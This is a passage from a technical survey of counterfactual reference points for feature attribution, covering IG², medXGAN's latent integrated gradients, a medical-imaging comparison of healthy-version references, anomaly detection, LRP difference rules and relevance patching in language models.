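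A successor, QuAC, replaces the many cycle-GANs with one StarGAN. According to Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, QuAC tries 100 thresholds per map and reverses the swap, pasting the highlighted part of the generated image into the real one. The resulting hybrid is a counterfactual without most of the generator's unnecessary changes.

The laboratory used QuAC to investigate a systematic error. Kenyon cells, a type of neuron involved in smell, release acetylcholine, but the classifier nearly always predicts dopamine. The researchers translated these synapses back to the correct class and annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring explanations. They already knew three of the frequent changes from synapses that the model classifies correctly. So Kenyon cells may look more like the dopamine examples in the training data, and the classifier's mistake may not be arbitrary. One of the changes is in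 the length of the gap between the neurons, which is related to the number of partners a synapse has, and biologists can count these partners.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) continues the work on cycle-consistent GANs, applying them to tuberculosis and brain-tumour images. Murtaza argues that classifiers need only a minimal set of features, so maps based on a classifier miss other visible signs of disease. The goal here is to find everything that distinguishes the classes rather than to explain a classifier.

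### IG² and GradCF

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, dispense with the generator and use the classifier's own gradients to construct the reference. Their search starts at the explained input and moves towards a real image $s$ of another class, but in terms of what the network makes of it rather than its pixels. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. With $x_0 = x$, each step is

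$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x_t} \|h(x_t) - h(s)\|_2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The image where the search ends is the reference, which they call GradCF. The sample $s$ only guides the search and is not itself the reference.

The images visited along the way form the path from input to reference, so the same search produces both. The attribution adds up the slope of the original class's score times the size of each step:

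$$\phi_i = \sum_t (x_{t,i} - x_{t+1,i})\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_t) .$$

Each step is a gradient, so every term multiplies two gradients, which is why the method is called IG². As with other paths, the attributions approximately sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ if the steps are small.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the path with $f = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at (3, 3). On a straight line from (0, 0), $x_1$ is always the larger term, so IG gives it all 3 units of credit. Their search first lowers $x_1$ to 2, where the terms are equal, and then has to lower both inputs until it ends at (0, 1), so $x_2$ gets some credit. However, the second part of this path follows the kink in the function, the case that Lerma and Lucas showed to be a problem for the completeness proof. How the last 2 units are divided depends on which side of the kink the small steps fall on.

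Zhuo and Ge require that the model assign a counterfactual reference to a different class, and that the reference be near the data manifold and related to the explained input. GANMEX has similar requirements, but the reference must be as close as possible to the input, which is stricter than being related to it. GradCF doesn't have to be a small change to the input, so Zhuo and Ge say it is neither a standard counterfactual nor an adversarial attack.

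Their claim that GradCF meets the second requirement is doubtful. The search follows the classifier's gradients through pixel space, as an adversarial attack does, but without the usual limit on distance or a generative model to keep it on the manifold. It is meant to match a real image's activations, but an unrealistic image can produce similar ones. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, address this weakness by running the attack along a low-dimensional manifold.

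On ImageNet photographs, Zhuo and Ge measured how well each method's map separated the object from its surroundings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IG² scored 0.805, compared with 0.747 for KernelSHAP, 0.666 for expected gradients and 0.536 for IG from black. IG² later scored poorly on medical images, which the next section covers.

To find out whether the reference or the path was responsible, they tested combinations on maps of defects in silicon wafers:

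| Path | Reference | Separates the defect (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Training data | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG²'s own path | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Nearly all of the improvement in locating the defect comes from the reference, and most of the improvement in insertion comes from the path. Yet in the main comparison on the same wafers, expected gradients, which averages over real wafers without defects, located the defect just as well, with a score of 0.850. IG² is also slow. It usually needs about ten guiding samples, and it took 108 seconds on an ImageNet photograph, compared with 8 for IG.

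### A different rival, a different map

Zhuo and Ge found that the map depends heavily on the class of the guiding sample, but little on which sample is chosen from that class. When they explained a handwritten 5 with samples of 3, 6 and 9, the map highlighted a different area each time. They then filled in the highlighted areas, and the network classified the altered digit as a 3, a 6 or a 9. This is good evidence for the maps because it tests the model directly. Expected gradients emphasised the upper right corner of the 5 instead, and erasing that corner didn't change the prediction.

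For photographs, they compared guiding samples from the model's other top predictions with samples from random classes. The scores measure how well the map separates the object:

| Photographs | Similar classes | Random classes |
|---|---|---|
| With other objects in the picture | 0.905 | 0.864 |
| With a plain background | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| All | 0.798 | 0.805 |

Similar classes produced cleaner but less complete maps. For a photograph of a saxophone, they reduced the credit given to the player. Zhuo and Ge suggest choosing the rival accordingly, which gives better-looking maps but means selecting a comparison for how its map looks. The player may well be part of why the model recognises a saxophone, and a different rival can remove him from the map without changing the model.

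A feature can lose credit when the rival class shares it. For example, a question classifier labelled "What was the name of the Protestant revolt against the supremacy of the Pope?" as asking for an entity. The word "revolt" got credit with almost every rival class. The word "name" also got credit, except when the rival class was people or places, because questions about those ask for names too.

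In the fruit model, only the comparison with a chilli shows that the model uses shape, so the user needs a second map. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible rivals for each image, and GANMEX leaves open how to combine the comparisons with them into a single one-against-all explanation.

By default, Zhuo and Ge average over guiding samples from several random classes. This produces one attribution map, but it mixes different comparisons, as averaging over training images does.

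A rival class is therefore most useful when the user already has one in mind, such as the correct class for a misclassified image or a normal wafer for a defective one. Otherwise, the model's second-ranked class is a reasonable choice. It will often be similar to the predicted class, which also makes the counterfactual easier to generate. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that a cycle-GAN could turn a mouse into a tree. But similar classes share the most features. If the only workable rivals for a goldfinch are other birds, none of the maps is likely to assign much importance to its beak or feathers, even though they help identify it as a bird.

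## Healthy versions of a patient's image as references

Medicine is a good place to try counterfactual references because the class to compare against is usually obvious. Someone who asks why a model classified a scan as diseased normally wants a comparison with a healthy one. An all-zero reference is also a weak alternative because low values can themselves be a symptom.

A healthy reference isn't suited to every medical question. For example, if a model sorts swallowing disorders by how weak the contractions are, a healthy reference can show why the model found a disorder but not why it chose one disorder over another.

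### medXGAN and latent integrated gradients

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a healthy version of the patient's image as the reference for IG three years before Geiger and colleagues did. It generates images with a GAN that has two latent codes, $z_1$ for the anatomy and $z_2$ for the disease. During training, $z_2$ is all zeros for a healthy image and a random draw for a diseased one, because a given anatomy has one healthy state but can show a disease in many ways. As in GANMEX, the classifier being explained takes part in the training.

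To explain a real scan, they search for the two codes whose image best matches the scan's pixels and the classifier's output for it. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives the healthy version. The attribution, which they call latent integrated gradients (LIG), is

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i = \big[G_i(z_1, z_2) - G_i(z_1, 0)\big] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

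where $G$ is the generator. Every image on this path comes from the generator, so the path should stay closer to real scans than a straight line through pixel space.

In exchange, the formula loses completeness. It multiplies each pixel's total change by its average slope, as IG does, but this gives the right total only if every pixel changes at a constant speed. For $f = ab$ and the curved path $a = \alpha$, $b = \alpha^2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes for $a$ and $b$ are $\alpha^2$ and $\alpha$. These average 1/3 and 1/2, so the credits sum to 5/6, although the output rises by 1. Weighting each slope by the feature's speed at that moment would give credits of 1/3 and 2/3 and restore the total.

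Dravid and colleagues tested the method on a brain-tumour classifier that was right 85.2% of the time. LIG gave a nonzero score to about a fifth as many pixels as IG from a black image (a ratio of 0.21). This shows that LIG's maps are more concentrated, but not that they highlight the right pixels, since a map with a nonzero score at only one irrelevant pixel would have an even lower ratio.

In another test, they replaced the highlighted pixels with the image's average intensity and measured how far the classifier's probability of disease fell. The drop was 0.97 on brain scans and 0.91 on chest X-rays, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for GradCAM. This test used the plain difference between the diseased and healthy images, though, so it didn't test how well those images work as the endpoints of an IG path.

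The method also depends on reproducing the patient's scan, and Dravid and colleagues show examples where this fails on unusual images, such as heavily zoomed-in scans. Geiger and colleagues object that LIG never explains the real scan, because both ends of the path are generated images.

Training a new GAN for every classifier is another drawback. *Global Counterfactual Directions* avoids this by combining LIG with a diffusion model trained independently of the classifier. The method finds the reference using only the classifier's outputs, and a latent-space direction found with one image can change the classifier's decision across a whole dataset.

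### Patient records

*Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell and Seisenberger, 2023) applies the idea to tabular medical records rather than images. As described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Science* (Duell, 2023), the procedure needs no generative model. It finds the nearest record in the dataset that belongs to the other class, draws a straight line to it from the patient's record, and uses the point where the line crosses the decision boundary as the counterfactual.

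Stopping at the boundary gives a reference with a nearly neutral prediction. But that point is a blend of two patients and may not describe a possible patient. If one patient took part in a clinical trial and the other didn't, the blend might have a value of 0.4 for trial participation. Duell also tried counterfactuals from two existing search methods, one of them DiCE, and illustrated all three versions on a breast-cancer patient. Geiger and colleagues point out that this work didn't compare the counterfactual with other references, so it didn't show whether the counterfactual was a better choice.

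A follow-up, *QUCE* (2024), generates the counterfactual and learns the path to it, and aims to keep both close to the data. For sequences of medical codes from health records, *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) uses the average embedding over a validation set instead of a counterfactual. This average is a typical reference in the sense used in the earlier section.

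### Geiger and colleagues' comparison

Geiger and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They trained a classifier for each of three datasets and explained the classifiers' outputs for 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with a tumour. Each image came with a mask marking the diseased region.

Two methods generated the healthy versions. The first follows the classifier's gradient through the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE) until the classifier is 99% confident that the image is healthy. The second uses a diffusion model guided by the label "healthy" rather than by the classifier. It adds noise 70% of the way to static for manometry and brain scans but only 20% for X-rays. A final step blends weakly changed areas back towards the original scan, which keeps many small generation errors out of the reference.

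The table gives two scores for each reference. The percentage is the share of the total attribution that falls outside the mask, so lower is better. The second number is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it. For the pixels above any cutoff in the ranking, precision is the share that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask they cover. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, roughly the share of the image that the mask covers.

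| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85%, 0.19 | 92%, 0.12 | 65%, 0.39 |
| Ones | 88%, 0.15 | 90%, 0.15 | 84%, 0.21 |
| Blurred | 89%, 0.12 | 87%, 0.14 | 81%, 0.21 |
| 50 random training images | 83%, 0.22 | 92%, 0.12 | 75%, 0.35 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75%, 0.23 | 85%, 0.15 | 60%, 0.44 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 72%, 0.32 | 88%, 0.13 | 61%, 0.45 |
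| 50 healthy versions, diffusion | 74%, 0.26 | 85%, 0.15 | 60%, 0.45 |
| 50 healthy versions, VAE | 74%, 0.31 | 87%, 0.14 | 62%, 0.46 |

The best counterfactual reference nearly doubled the share of credit inside the mask compared with a reference of zeros, from 15% to 28% for manometry and from 8% to 15% for chest X-rays. For brain scans, the share rose from 35% to 40%. Zeros already did fairly well there, probably because a contrast agent makes most of the tumours bright.

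The case for healthy versions is weakest for chest X-rays. An all-ones reference tied with the best counterfactual on the ranking score, which makes sense because a collapsed lung can appear as a dark region, and an all-ones image differs strongly from it. Using the VAE's healthy version as the reference left slightly more credit outside the mask than using a blurred copy. The diffusion model's version beat the blurred copy by only two percentage points, although Geiger and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

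Generating 50 counterfactuals instead of one made little difference. This isn't surprising if the 50 are small variations on the same healthy image.

### How healthy are the healthy versions?

The X-ray results may be weak because the generators didn't work very well on X-rays. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each set of images was from real healthy images. The distance was 414 for the diseased X-rays, and still 348 for the healthy versions generated by the diffusion model and 388 for those generated by the VAE. Two sets of real healthy X-rays were only 21 apart.

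On brain scans, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291, while the diffusion model reduced it only to 814. But the two references scored almost the same against the masks, so a reference that is closer to healthy by this measure doesn't necessarily give a better map. The measure is also biased towards the VAE, because the classifier guides the VAE's search towards "healthy". This should move the classifier's features in that direction, as an adversarial example might.

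They also found that the generators' average change per pixel was larger inside the mask than outside it on every dataset, by a factor of 3.6 to 5.4 on brain scans but only 1.7 to 2.1 on X-rays. Because the diseased region is small, most of the total change was still outside it.

### Healthy scans from other people

A simpler approach is to use a healthy scan from the training data as the reference. The next table compares this with the generated versions and includes the related methods that Geiger and colleagues tested.

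| Method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average healthy scan | 81%, 0.21 | 91%, 0.11 | 83%, 0.18 |
| One random healthy scan | 83%, 0.18 | 94%, 0.07 | 75%, 0.28 |
| 50 random healthy scans | 82%, 0.24 | 92%, 0.12 | 74%, 0.37 |
| Duell's method | 81%, 0.20 | 90%, 0.12 | 72%, 0.31 |
| LIG, adapted to the VAE | 80%, 0.24 | 96%, 0.04 | 84%, 0.15 |
| IG² | 88%, 0.11 | 96%, 0.04 | 91%, 0.07 |
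| Raw difference, diffusion | 91%, 0.14 | 97%, 0.03 | 90%, 0.14 |
| Raw difference, VAE | 87%, 0.33 | 97%, 0.03 | 89%, 0.16 |

Restricting the 50 training images to healthy ones improved the share outside the mask by at most one percentage point, though some of the unrestricted images were presumably healthy too. The generated versions did better, by 7 to 14 points in the best case for each dataset. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the same patient's anatomy, and relatively little from the reference being healthy. This is expected from the IG formula, since another person's ribs or skull differ from the patient's almost everywhere.

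IG² did worse than a reference of all zeros on all three datasets, even though Zhuo and Ge had found it the best at picking out objects in photographs. Nothing in its search keeps the reference realistic, so it may change a scan in places that have no medical meaning. The experiment doesn't show that this is why it did worse.

Geiger and colleagues also tried Guided IG, which changes the path, and its scores matched those of the all-zeros reference to two decimal places on every dataset. This is a little odd, because Guided IG and ordinary IG worked best with different references on photographs.

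### The real scan or its reconstruction

The comparison with LIG isn't quite a test of Dravid and colleagues' method. Geiger and colleagues replaced the GAN with their VAE, and the formula they give follows a straight line in pixel space between two decoded images, the reconstructed scan and its healthy version, rather than a path through latent space. This makes it ordinary IG with the same reference as their own VAE method, except that it explains the reconstruction instead of the real scan.

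Explaining the reconstruction increased the share of credit outside the mask from 72% to 80% for manometry, from 88% to 96% for X-rays and from 61% to 84% for brain scans. It should have reduced that share, because it keeps the generator's reconstruction errors out of the comparison.

One possible explanation is that the VAE fails to reproduce some of the disease. The missing part of a tumour would then be absent from both the reconstruction and the healthy version, so only a comparison with the real scan would attribute anything to it. The computing times for X-rays fit this explanation. The search for a healthy version took 0.06 seconds on X-rays, against more than 2 seconds on the other datasets, so the classifier may have labelled something close to the initial reconstruction as healthy. If so, part of the VAE reference's success comes from poor reconstruction rather than from the search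 for a counterfactual.

### Do the gradients help?

A reader could also skip IG and look only at what the generator changed. The raw difference between the two images did as well as IG on three of four datasets in Eckstein and colleagues' experiments, but it did much worse in Geiger and colleagues' experiments, where 87% to 97% of the difference was outside the mask. The gradients evidently filtered out many changes that had little effect on the classifier.

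The exception is the ranking score for manometry, where the VAE's raw difference scored 0.33 and IG with the same reference scored 0.32. The ranking score can disagree with the other score because it doesn't measure how large the attributions are. The diseased pixels may rank highly even when most of a map's total attribution is in thousands of faint changes elsewhere.

All of these results come from one research group, which developed the references and also ran the competing methods. The experiments cover only IG and closely related methods, with one type of classifier. Even the best reference left 60% of the attribution outside the mask on brain scans and 85% on chest X-rays. Some of that attribution may be correct, since the classifier may use the surrounding tissue, but a comparison with expert masks would count it as an error.

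### Computing cost

Most of the extra computing time goes to training the generator. On a single graphics card, the VAE took about half an hour each for manometry and brain scans, and just over an hour for X-rays. The diffusion model took 11 to 12 hours for each of the two smaller datasets and about 41 hours for X-rays. Its longer training gave it an advantage only on X-rays, since the VAE did as well or better on the other two datasets.

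Generating one healthy version then takes at most about 2.5 seconds. The VAE takes hardly any longer to generate fifty, because it only has to decode variations on a code it has already found. The diffusion model has to generate each one separately, so fifty take about half a minute for a manometry recording or a brain scan.

### Normal references in anomaly detection

Anomaly detection has a similar natural contrast. An anomaly detector learns from normal data and scores how unusual each new input is, so the obvious question is what distinguishes an anomaly from a normal case. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, compared references on two datasets. One contains the accounting records of a simulated company, including 86 cases of fraud in which auditing experts marked the suspicious entries. The other contains photographs of wire mesh, 57 of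 them with defects outlined by hand.

They tried the average of the training data, zeros, the nearest normal example and an optimised reference. The optimised reference comes from a search by Takeishi and Kawahara that minimises

$$m(u) + \gamma\, d(x, u),$$

where $m$ is the anomaly score and $d$ is the distance from the explained input. This is a search for a counterfactual without any requirement that the result be realistic.

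The table shows how often, in percent, an anomalous feature ranks above a normal one.

| Reference | Fraud, IG | Fraud, SHAP | Mesh, IG | Mesh, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 78.8 | 74.4 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| Zeros | 84.4 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Nearest normal example | 54.9 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 66.8 |
| Optimised | 90.8 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 57.7 |

The average of many wire meshes is a poor reference because it isn't a normal mesh. Tritscher and colleagues show that pasting it over a bent wire removes the defect but creates a new anomaly. The nearest normal example did worst on the fraud records, where IG scored 54.9, barely above the 52.3 they got by multiplying random noise by the record. This is probably because the nearest normal record still differs from the fraudulent one in many entries unrelated to the fraud, the same problem as with another patient's scan.

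The optimised reference was the best by far for IG. But Tritscher and colleagues couldn't distinguish the optimised mesh images from the originals by eye, and the bent wires were still there. The search had found adversarial examples, whose tiny changes close to the defects made the detector classify the mesh as normal.

This also affects how to interpret Geiger and colleagues' results. A reference can score 96.2 against hand-drawn outlines without showing a normal mesh, so a good match with a mask doesn't confirm that the reference is a realistic counterfactual. With SHAP, the optimised mesh references had the worst score of the four, 57.7, so a reference that works well for one attribution method may not work for another. Tritscher and colleagues suggest constraining the search to plausible inputs, as counterfactual generators already do, but they didn't test whether the high scores would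 stay high under that constraint.

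## Relevance propagation with a counterfactual reference

Most experiments with counterfactual references have used IG, which explicitly takes a reference input. In LRP each neuron has its own reference point, and running a counterfactual through the network supplies all of these points as activations. LRP can then divide the difference between the outputs for the original input and the counterfactual among the input features, instead of dividing the original output itself.

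### Dividing differences

Let $x_j$ be the output of neuron $j$ for the explained input and $x'_j$ its output for the reference, and write $\Delta x_j = x_j - x'_j$. Let $z_k$ be the weighted sum, including the bias, that enters neuron $k$ before the ReLU. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels:

$$\Delta z_k = \sum_{j \ge 1} \Delta x_j\, w_{jk} .$$

The output neuron starts with a relevance of $f(x) - f(x')$. Each layer then passes its relevance down in proportion to the terms of this sum:

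$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\Delta x_j\, w_{jk}}{\sum_{l \ge 1} \Delta x_l\, w_{lk}}\, R_k .$$

This is LRP-0 with a difference in activation in place of every activation.

It is also DeepLIFT with what Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule. They work with multipliers, $m_j = R_j / \Delta x_j$, which give the credit per unit of difference. A multiplier resembles a slope, except that it covers the whole distance between the two activations. For a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight, and for a ReLU it is the change in output divided by the change in input, $\Delta x_k / \Delta z_k$. Multipliers obey a chain rule, as slopes do:

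$$m_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{\Delta x_k}{\Delta z_k}\, m_k .$$

Multiplying both sides by $\Delta x_j$ and writing $R_k$ for $m_k\, \Delta x_k$ gives the propagation formula above, so the two rules are the same. Anders and colleagues also list DeepLIFT among the methods that software can implement within the LRP framework.

The rule is complete, meaning that the relevances of the input features sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. When we sum $R_j$ over all the neurons in a layer, the fractions for each neuron $k$ add up to 1, which leaves $\sum_k R_k$, so every layer has the same total. Only a neuron with $\Delta z_k = 0$ needs separate treatment. Its output is the same in both runs, so its relevance is zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues use its slope as the multiplier. The relevances it passes down then sum to zero.

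LRP-0 assigns some relevance to the biases, which can make its feature scores jump. For a neuron that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$, it gives the feature no relevance at $x = 9.9$. At $x = 10.1$, it gives the feature 10.1 and the bias −10, although the output has risen by only 0.1. The difference rule with a reference of 0 gives the feature 0.1 at $x = 10.1$.

### An example with two counterfactuals

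Let $f = \max(0, a + b - 1) - \max(0, a - 1)$, and let the input to be explained be $(a, b) = (2, 1)$. The two hidden neurons output 2 and 1, so $f = 1$.

| Method | Reference $(a', b')$ | Output there | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | None | – | 0 | 1 |
| Difference rule | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference rule | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference rule | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

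LRP-0 gives $a$ a credit of 2 through the first neuron and −2 through the second, for a total of zero. This total is misleading, because lowering $a$ to 0 would reduce the output to zero. The function rises with $a$ only until $a$ reaches 1, so it has saturated at $a = 2$.

With (0, 1) as the reference, the sum entering the first neuron rises from 0 to 2 and the neuron's output rises by the same amount, so its multiplier is 1. The sum entering the second neuron rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The credit of $a$ is therefore $2 \times 1 - 2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. With (2, 0) as the reference, only $b$ changes, so $b$ receives all the credit.

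Both counterfactuals bring the output to zero, but they lead to opposite explanations. The choice of counterfactual therefore matters as much for LRP as for IG.

The last row also qualifies a result by Ancona and colleagues, repeated in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), that the Rescale rule with a reference of zero coincides with gradient times input and with LRP's simplest rule. This holds for a ReLU network without biases, but here the biases make the credits 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 0 and 1.

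### Compared with integrated gradients

IG gives the same credits as the difference rule for all three references in the table. The two methods agree on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Along IG's straight line, the sum entering each hidden neuron changes at a constant rate. The neuron's average slope along the line is therefore its total change in output divided by its total change in input, which is the Rescale multiplier.

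In deeper networks the two methods can disagree. For example, $\max(0, \max(0, a - 1) + b - 1)$ rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). The difference rule uses only each neuron's values at these two points, and it gives each feature 1/2. IG gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$, because the output rises only in the last third of the line between the points, where $a$ grows twice as fast as $b$.

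The difference rule loses information, but it has an advantage over IG when the reference is a realistic counterfactual. It runs the model only on the two images, whereas IG evaluates the model on blends of them, which may be unrealistic. The difference rule also takes less compute, since it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The Rescale rule has a weakness when inputs cancel inside a neuron. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$. At $(3, 2)$, with a reference of $(0, 0)$, the rule assigns $3 - 3 = 0$ to $a$ and the full output of 2 to $b$, although raising either input alone from zero would have left the output at zero. Integrated gradients (IG) assigns the same values.

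To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues add a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron as two players and computes their Shapley values. In the example, the hidden neuron receives +3 from $a$ and −2 from $b$. Adding the +3 raises the neuron's output by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. Adding the −2 changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −2 if it comes second, an average of −1. Subtracting these averages from the inputs' direct contributions, which are 3 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, gives each input a credit of 1.

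RevealCancel isn't always better than Rescale. If the positive and negative contributions to an inactive neuron are just noise, Rescale ignores them, but RevealCancel may give them credit. On simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

Their DNA experiments also included a reference that resembles a counterfactual. They shuffled the letters of each sequence several times and averaged the results over the shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps the letter frequencies but usually destroys the short patterns that the network had learned to detect. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks*, a 2021 survey, describes a similar option for images, where the reference can be a picture with the property one wants to measure differences against.

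### Root points and the other LRP rules

Deep Taylor decomposition cannot use the counterfactual's activations as its root points, because a root of the network need not be a root of its neurons. In the example, $f$ is zero at (2, 0), but both hidden neurons output 1 there.

The other counterfactual, (0, 1), is a root of the first neuron and lies outside the second neuron's active region. Expanding the second neuron with its active slope gives $a$ a credit of 2, though the neuron's output is only 1. The credits for $f$ then sum to 0 instead of 1. The second neuron's slope is 0 at the reference, and using that slope makes the credits sum to 2. The difference rule's multiplier of 1/2 gives the right total because it accounts for the kink, so the rule doesn't need the two inputs to lie in the same linear region.

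Propagating differences from a counterfactual reference means giving up the rules that LRP's developers recommend for most layers. Those rules favour positive weights and were designed for activations that can't be negative, but differences can have either sign. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 1 and −1, and its inputs differ from the reference by 1, −1 and −1. The sum entering the neuron changes by 1, but z-plus would keep only the first two terms, which add up to 0, and divide by that. The gamma rule can have the same problem.

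This leaves a version of LRP-0, which Samek and colleagues advise against using in deep networks because its reference is far from real data. A realistic counterfactual doesn't have that problem, but experiments are needed to test whether the resulting maps are as clean as those from the recommended rules.

### Contrasting classes on a single input

LRP can also make a comparison without a second input. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to three standard image classifiers, using z-plus in all layers above the first, and found that the maps for different classes were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map both showed both animals. They argue that the pattern of active neurons largely determines where relevance can go, and that this pattern is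 the same whichever class one explains.

Their contrastive LRP subtracts a second map from the first:

$$R^{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R^{\mathrm{dual}}) .$$

The dual map represents the opposite of the explained class. One version starts from all the other classes and divides the explained class's score equally among them. Another reverses the sign of the weights leading to the explained class. With either version, the maps for the photograph separated the zebra from the elephant.

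Gu and colleagues tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the class's activation fell. On AlexNet the drop was 0.162 for LRP, and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG16 the contrastive versions were only slightly better than LRP, with drops of 0.384 and 0.391 compared with 0.371. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, did better than all three at 0.448. The contrastive maps also placed more of their relevance on the object, but the maps for similar classes still look alike.

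Contrastive LRP compares classes, not inputs. It can show which parts of the zebra photograph favour "zebra", but it doesn't provide an image that the model would have classified as something else. It also isn't complete, since its two relevance maps distribute the same score and their difference therefore sums to zero. The total after removing the negative values doesn't correspond to any difference in output either.

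### Reference outputs for regression

A model that predicts a price or an energy has no decision boundary, so someone has to choose a value to compare the prediction with. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain $f(x) - \tilde y$, where $\tilde y$ is a reference output that the user chooses. In their example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 in an auction, and the model predicts the selling price, which is the higher bid. If the reference is a price of zero, both bidders share the credit about equally. If it is the seller's base price of 1,000, the quantity of interest is the extra 100, and the researchers argue that the first bidder deserves all the credit for it.

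Subtracting $\tilde y$ from the output only changes the bias of the last layer. LRP treats biases as unexplained, so its relevance map stays essentially the same. One solution is to train a copy of the network on $f(x) - \tilde y$ for a relevant range of outputs, while keeping the last layer's biases fixed. The copy may then use different features from the original.

The other solution restructures the last layers without changing the function. It replaces the reference output with a list of reference activations $\tilde a_j$ whose weighted sum is $\tilde y$, and explains the differences $a_j - \tilde a_j$. Many lists satisfy this condition, and Letzgus and colleagues choose one that cancels most of the largest activations, so that the explanation concentrates on finer effects.

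In the auction, the network computes the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their absolute difference. With the z-plus rule, ordinary LRP credits the two bidders with 650 and 450. After restructuring, the credits are 77.5 and 22.5, which is closer to 100 and 0. Restructuring doesn't change the function, so the proportions change because of how the network computes it.

The reference activations in this example are those of a real input, bids of 1,000 and 900, but in general they needn't belong to any input. If we use that input as the reference and apply the difference rule through every layer down to the input, the first bidder gets a relevance of 100 and the second gets 0. Restructuring uses the same reference near the output but then returns to ordinary LRP, which compares the bids with zero.

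Letzgus and colleagues also mention that the reference point could be a counterfactual, which they describe as a point similar to $x$ but without the pattern that caused the classification. They report that both solutions did substantially better than shifting or scaling an ordinary LRP map when judged against Shapley values on five small datasets.

### Relevance patching in language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models can often create a counterfactual by writing a second prompt. In activation patching, they run the model on the original prompt, replace one component's activation with its value under the second prompt, and measure the change in output. This is a direct intervention, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activation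 by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation at the original prompt.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the slope by a coefficient from LRP. If $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are a component's activations under the original and the second prompt, relevance patching estimates the effect of the replacement as

$$\hat c = \sum_i (n'_i - n_i)\, \rho_i ,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the relevance of activation $i$ divided by the activation itself. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

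They tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", where the right continuation is "John". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with activation patching for five of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second. The residual stream is the running total that carries information from layer to layer, and the MLPs are the ordinary neuron layers between the attention layers.

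| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, with the attention outputs of GPT-2 small as the only exception. The correlations for relevance patching were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models in use today.

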